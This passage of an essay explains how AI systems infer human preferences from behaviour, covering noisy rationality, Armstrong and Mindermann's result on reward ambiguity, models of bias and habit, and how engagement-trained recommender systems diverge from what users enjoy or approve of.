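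To get from behaviour to reward, the system needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they choose better options exponentially more often:

P(option) ∝ e^(α × value)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α sets how consistently the person picks the better option. If α is 0, he chooses at random, and as α grows he gets closer to always choosing the best option. Researchers call this noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality. With two options, it gives the same logistic function that turned the man's pull towards browsing into a probability. The system runs the calculation in reverse:

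value of browsing − value of novel = ln(P / (1 − P)) / α

Here P is the share of evenings on which he browses. If P is 0.77 and α is 1, the system infers that browsing is worth 1.2 more than the novel. But he enjoys the novel 4 more than browsing. The extra effort of reading reduces the novel's lead by 2.8, and his browsing habit reduces it by another 2.4, which puts browsing ahead by 1.2.

Watching him for longer doesn't help, because the system only becomes more certain that he prefers browsing. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.8 to 1.8 after 100 evenings and from about 1.1 to 1.4 after 1,000. Changing α doesn't help either, because it changes the size of the inferred difference but not its sign.

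The figure of 1.2 is a good measure of how much more he wants to browse in that room, and it predicts his behaviour there well, but it is a poor measure of what he enjoys or approves of. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the similar example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well without identifying what they value.

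### What moving the book reveals

Another man might browse on 77% of evenings because he prefers browsing. Suppose he has no habit, doesn't mind effort, and gets 8.2 units of enjoyment from browsing and 7 from the novel. In the original room, he behaves exactly like the first man. The table shows how often each would browse if the situation changed.

| Situation | Enjoys the novel more | Enjoys browsing more |
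|---|---|---|
| The book is in another room | 77% | 77% |
| The book is within reach | 21% | 77% |
| The book is within reach and the usual cues are missing | 2% | 77% |

Moving the book lets the system tell the two men apart and estimate how much the first man minds effort. If the move lowered the effort of reading by a known 2.5 and the inferred difference in value also changed by 2.5, the system can conclude that k is 1. Removing the cues then reveals the influence of habit, and the remaining difference is in enjoyment.

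The estimate depends on knowing how much effort the move saved. If the move saved only 1, because getting into the story still takes effort, a system that assumed a saving of 2.5 would estimate k as 0.4 instead of 1. It would then attribute too little of his browsing to effort and conclude that, effort aside, the two options attract him about equally.

In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) developed a general method that estimates which situation would reveal most about a person's reward and selects it for a demonstration. They tested it in gridworlds, simple simulated environments in which an agent moves from square to square. For the man on the sofa, such a method would be most useful if it also treated his habit and his dislike of effort as unknowns, because otherwise it would have no basis for choosing to move the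 book.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of observation can fully solve this problem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what he wants, and a planner p, which turns it into behaviour π:

p(R) = π

The planner p contains all the person's skill and errors, including any effect of habit. The observer sees only the person's behaviour, π, and has to infer both p and the reward function R. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces exactly that behaviour whatever the reward.

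Because of this, a system that acts on its guess can do badly. Its regret is how much more reward it could have got if it had known the true reward function. Whatever the system does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function that fits the evidence.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether simplicity would pick out a sensible explanation. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and found three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be.

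| What the person wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | He does what he does regardless |
| To do exactly what he does at every moment | He picks whatever he wants most at that moment |
| To avoid exactly what he does at every moment | He picks whatever he wants least at that moment |

A sensible account of the man on the sofa is longer because it has to describe his enjoyment, his habit and his dislike of effort separately. An account in which he has the opposite tastes and consistently works against them would be about as long, so a preference for simplicity can't rule it out.

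The argument about simplicity is less conclusive than the first result because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and argue only that their conclusion holds for reasonable languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it also covers the experiment with the book. Perhaps the man values reading books that are within reach but not books from another room. That would explain both the 77% and the 21% without appealing to effort. Most people would reject this explanation because they reasonably assume that a novel is equally good wherever it was lying, but that assumption doesn't come from his behaviour.

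Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and compare their result to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. They don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share many of these assumptions, and designers could build them into a system.

Another approach, proposed in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), is to learn how to infer reward from examples of behaviour for which the reward is already known. For example, the man could rate his enjoyment on some evenings, and the system could learn how his choices depart from his ratings. Somebody still has to decide that the ratings are the right standard, but this makes the normative assumption explicit, so people can debate it.

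### Modelling human error

A system can make better inferences if its designers know roughly how people err. Evans and colleagues built present bias and false beliefs into their model. In one of their examples, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had simply wanted a doughnut, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop.

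In the model, Alice prefers the café but didn't foresee that she would give in to temptation up close. Beth did foresee it. Her detour is evidence that she prefers the café, because it would make little sense if she were happy to end up with a doughnut. The limits people set on their own phones provide similar evidence.

The algorithm calculates the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error, given the person's route. In a third example, someone chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, while a model without present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts.

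Fifty people saw the same three choices, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with their model, but we would expect a similar result if people were evenly split. Their other experiments give better support. In one, 120 people rated temptation as the most plausible of several explanations for Alice's and Beth's routes, though they had already seen evidence that both liked the café. Other participants, who had no such evidence and wrote their own explanations, mentioned mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. All of these experiments compare the model with people's guesses about a fictional character, so they can't show whether the model or the guesses are right about a real person.

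Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers decide what the simulated person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and loss aversion, and measured how well a system could infer each person's reward. When the system treated a biased person as noisily rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias often helped a lot, even when the system misjudged how strong the bias was.

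The simulations also showed that errors can reveal preferences. In one example, a driver who plans far ahead merges into traffic in the same way whether or not he cares about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake, which reveals his preference. The system gained about half of the information it needed to identify the simulated driver's preferences when he planned three steps ahead, and almost none when he planned seven steps ahead.

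The same can be true of effort and habit. Someone who always did what he enjoyed most would read every evening, whether he enjoyed the novel slightly or much more than browsing. The man on the sofa would browse on 77% of evenings if his enjoyment of the novel were 7, but on only 31% if it were 9. A system could therefore infer how much he enjoyed the book from how often he browsed, but only if it knew quite accurately how strong his habit was and how much he minded effort.

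### Learning the errors from data

Nobody has a complete list of human errors, and an AI system that attributes a person's behaviour to the wrong error can do worse than one that assumes no error. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a system that attributed his behaviour to impatience might conclude that he enjoys writing all night and delete the draft so that he can write it again.

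They therefore trained a neural network to learn the planner from data. This requires further assumptions, so they tried two. In one version, they first trained the network on 7,000 examples of behaviour with known rewards. In the other, they gave it no rewards but started it as a model of someone who chooses perfectly, then adjusted it to fit the data. The behaviour came from 12 kinds of simulated agent, most of them biased, moving around gridworlds. The researchers then measured how much of the possible reward a system would get by acting on what it had inferred.

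| How the system modelled the agents | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that they choose perfectly | 67% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learned the planner from examples with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned the planner, starting from perfect choice | 86% |
| Learned the planner without either assumption | 3% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's proof: without a starting assumption, the network learned almost nothing useful about what the agents wanted.

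Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the neural network's less accurate planning, compared with a conventional algorithm, outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. When an agent chose perfectly, an exact planning algorithm obtained 98% of the possible reward and the networks about 87%. The conclusion holds for agents whose choices contained no random error. For agents whose only flaw was some randomness, however, the exact algorithm obtained just 9%, so learning may be more worthwhile with real people than the researchers concluded.

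Habit would cause a further difficulty. The method assumes that a person plans the same way in similar situations, which lets the network apply what it learns in one place to another. But two living rooms might look alike to the system even though the man has spent a hundred evenings browsing in only one of them.

People also change while a system is watching them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out which films he likes, and proves what an observer can infer from two kinds of learner.

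The first kind of learner makes fewer serious mistakes over time, so its average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can identify the best option by assuming it is whatever the learner chose last, but no method is guaranteed to work out how much better that option is than the others. The second kind keeps making random errors even after learning the true value of each option, and chooses better options exponentially more often. The observer can eventually work out how the values compare from how often this learner picks each option. This agrees with Chan's finding that imperfect choices can carry more information than perfect ones.

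Both results require the learner to eventually act on the true values. If repetition alone strengthens a habit, a person whose habit is growing may not do this. An observer who waited for the person's choices to stabilize, then treated them as considered preferences, would learn mostly about the habit.

### Habit and effort in recent models

This research mainly models present bias, false beliefs and random error. None of the models by Evans, Shah, Chan, Abdel Sadek and their colleagues includes a habit that grows with repetition or a separate cost of effort. More recently, *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people with limited memory, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models people who overlook things because their attention is limited. Attention matters for the man on the sofa because he may not think of the book when it is out of sight.

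The closest research on inferring effort costs is about movement. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what people minimise when they reach for something. They combined seven possible costs and let the weight of each change during the movement, which reduced the error in reconstructing people's movements by an average of 27%. The same set of weights worked well for different people and starting postures. This shows that a system can infer costs from behaviour when it has precise measurements, but the study examined how people move an arm, not how they decide whether an activity is worth the effort.

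Habit is harder to observe. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that one often can't tell from watching a single action whether it is habitual or goal-directed. To simulate lifelike people, the researchers therefore collected 571 habits, such as checking a watch while waiting and eating a snack that is in view, from questionnaires, psychological studies and existing datasets. An AI system could use such a list to identify actions that are likely to be habits, but not to determine whether a particular person has them.

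Economists have faced a version of this problem since the work of James Heckman in the early 1980s. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, explains that a person's choices may resemble his earlier ones because the earlier choices influenced him or because his tastes have stayed the same. Economists try to separate the two with models of "state-dependent demand", which allow for differences in people's tastes and then test whether past choices still matter. Even if past choices do matter, the cause may not be habit, since someone who watches the next episode of a series may just want to know what happens.

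### Learning from clicks

These problems arise on a huge scale in recommender systems, many of which rank posts or videos by how likely the user is to click, comment or keep watching. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) points out that this differs from what their designers want to predict, because people can click without thinking.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares platform designers to a party host. A guest has eaten nearly all the crisps, so the host refills the bowl. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that someone would take the crisps away. Even a host who cares only about the guest's happiness can't tell from the bowl which is true.

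Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the site. After each post, there is a probability p that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self can leave. The reflective self stays interested after each post with probability q. While it is interested, a post is worth v on average, and afterwards nothing. W is what the user could have gained by doing something else for as long as one post takes. The averages for a visit are:

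posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each equation, the first term covers the posts the user wants on reflection, and the second covers the posts he views after he would rather have stopped. The table compares two ways of changing the site, assuming v is 2 and W is 1.

| Change | q | p | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
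| Posts stay interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Posts are harder to stop viewing | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Posts are even harder to stop viewing | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, visits are equally long, but users benefit four times as much in one as in the other. A company that looked only at the length of visits couldn't tell the two cases apart. In the last row, the user expects a visit to do him more harm than good, so he stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. They also show that a change that makes posts harder to stop viewing isn't always bad, because it may also make the posts more valuable.

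The model fits the man on the sofa only in part. It assumes, as *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) does, that opening the site is a deliberate decision and that impulse takes over afterwards. If he has a habit, however, opening the site may be the least deliberate thing he does all evening. A system that gave more weight to his visits than to their length would then be relying on the wrong signal. The model also leaves out the effort of switching to something else. It therefore can't distinguish someone who stays because the book is in another room from someone who can't resist the next post, though bringing him the book would help only in the first case.

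### What people say about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

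People rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher, and they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The algorithm therefore increased use but hardly increased how much people said they wanted the tweets they saw.

It is less clear that people enjoyed the algorithm's tweets less. They felt angrier after reading them (0.27 standard deviations) but also slightly happier (0.12). Saying that one wants more tweets of a certain kind is probably closer to approving of them than to liking them. Someone might disapprove of political quarrels and still enjoy them.

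The researchers also built an alternative feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. This may be partly because there were only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

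### Quick choices as training data

Clicks may be a worse guide when people make them quickly. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a laboratory experiment on prejudice. Participants chose between films recommended by strangers, and the researchers randomly varied the strangers' names to suggest that they belonged to the participant's own group or another. Participants favoured recommendations from their own group, especially when they had to hurry. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones.

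Their model adds a bias to the usual formula. For a post by someone from another group:

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b)))

Here u is how much the user values the post, and b is the bias, which is larger when people choose quickly. If u is 2 and b is 0, the user clicks on 88% of such posts. If b is 0.4 instead, the user clicks on 77%, and a system that assumed noisy rationality would infer a value of 1.2 rather than 2.

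Agan and colleagues then examined two Facebook algorithms. The News Feed learned from people scrolling through posts, which users described as fairly automatic. "People You May Know" learned from decisions about whom to add as a friend, which users described as more deliberate. Among American users, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the same race, even when users had said they wanted to see both equally. The researchers found no such bias in "People You May Know." They saw the same pattern among Hindu and Muslim users in India.

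The two algorithms differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. People may also have hidden their prejudices when they told researchers what they wanted to see. Agan and colleagues reply that this should have affected the friend suggestions just as much. The laboratory experiment is stronger evidence because only the time pressure differed.

Neither part of the study measured habit or enjoyment, but its basic finding probably applies to both. In laboratory tests, old responses intrude mainly when people have very little time, so data from rapid scrolling should reflect habit more strongly than data from slower decisions. But slower decisions aren't less biased in every way, since people's stated wishes in Milli's study favoured their own political side.

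### Clicks, ratings and stated wishes

A system that wants to help people can use several kinds of evidence, and each measures something different.

| Evidence | What it mainly measures | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and time spent | Wanting | Mixes enjoyment with habit, effort and impulse |
| Ratings during or just after an activity | Liking | Few people give them, and only for things they chose |
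| Stated wishes | Approving | Cost nothing to express and may be what people think they should say |

Effort also affects which data a system gets. Clicking is part of using a site, but filling in a survey is an extra task, so companies have far more data on clicks. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe what users say they want. Ratings are also missing where they would be most useful. If the man never starts the novel, he never rates it, and the system keeps recommending things like the posts he did rate.

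Researchers have tried to combine the strengths of different signals. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses clicks and viewing time only to the extent that they predict what users say they value. Another method uses when people return to a site, on the theory that a good experience brings them back. That may work for a site someone visits occasionally, but a habitual user could be returning just because a cue, such as sitting on the sofa, triggers the habit.

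Even studies of how much people benefit can rely on choices as their measure. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which personalised rankings increased "consumer surplus" compared with a standard list of bestsellers. Economists normally calculate consumer surplus from what people choose, so the result shows that people got more of what they would choose, but it can't show that they enjoyed it more.

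### Enjoyment, choice or approval

Better data would still leave open what the system should aim for. In the browsing example, the answer depends on the target.

| Target | Better option |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment, ignoring effort | The novel, by 4 |
| Enjoyment minus the unpleasantness of effort | The novel, by 1.2 |
| Choice | Browsing, by 1.2 |
| Approval | Unknown until someone asks him |

The second row assumes that effort feels as bad as its influence on his choices suggests. If it feels worse, browsing might be the better option.

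Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, argue for a form of approval. They want algorithms to help people make the decision they would make after carefully considering all the information available to them. They write the error in a decision as:

ε = D − D*

What a person chooses can differ from what he would choose on full consideration. Someone who trusts people's choices assumes the two are the same. A government that enrols everyone in a pension plan assumes that nearly everyone errs in the same direction. Someone who trains a recommender on clicks assumes that the errors cancel out on average. Ludwig and colleagues think that people make real mistakes which differ from person to person, so a system has to find out what is right for each person.

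In one savings programme, workers could talk to an adviser. Of those who did, 28% raised their contributions at once, 56% chose to wait until their next pay rise, and 16% decided not to raise them. An AI system could offer such conversations to far more people. It might ask a man who spends his evenings on the sofa how he wants to spend them, and later remind him of his answer.

One proposed test of whether a decision reflects someone's considered judgement is to give a small random group more information and advice. People who have already thought the matter through should rarely change their minds. But persuasive advice can also change people's minds, so the test works only if the advice is fair. Approval is also an imperfect guide to enjoyment, since someone may sincerely decide to spend their evenings reading a worthy book and be bored by it.

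Alexander would probably object to the search for a single preference, because he thinks that talk of preferences oversimplifies such cases. He gives the example of people who eat popcorn at the cinema and almost nowhere else. They want popcorn more in a cinema than in a used-car dealership, so he sees no general answer to how much they want it.

One reader replied that it isn't strange for a preference for popcorn to depend on location. That is fair, since many preferences depend on circumstances. Most people want a coat only when it is cold, but they still have preferences about coats. An AI system could likewise record that the man prefers browsing when the book is in another room and reading when it is beside him.

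Another reader objected that Alexander's argument might correctly describe how people behave without establishing what they should aim for. The future can turn out only one way, so anyone who wants to influence it, including a system that helps people, needs some idea of what would be better. If the system can move the book, it decides which of the man's two preferences will apply, and it can't work out from either preference where the book should go.

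Checking whether enjoyment changes with the circumstances may help to decide such cases. A coat is more pleasant in the cold, and popcorn may be more enjoyable with a film, so it makes sense to want them only then. The man would presumably enjoy the novel just as much whichever room it was in, so its location changes only how much he wants to read it. That is a reason to bring him the book, at least if he agrees when asked.
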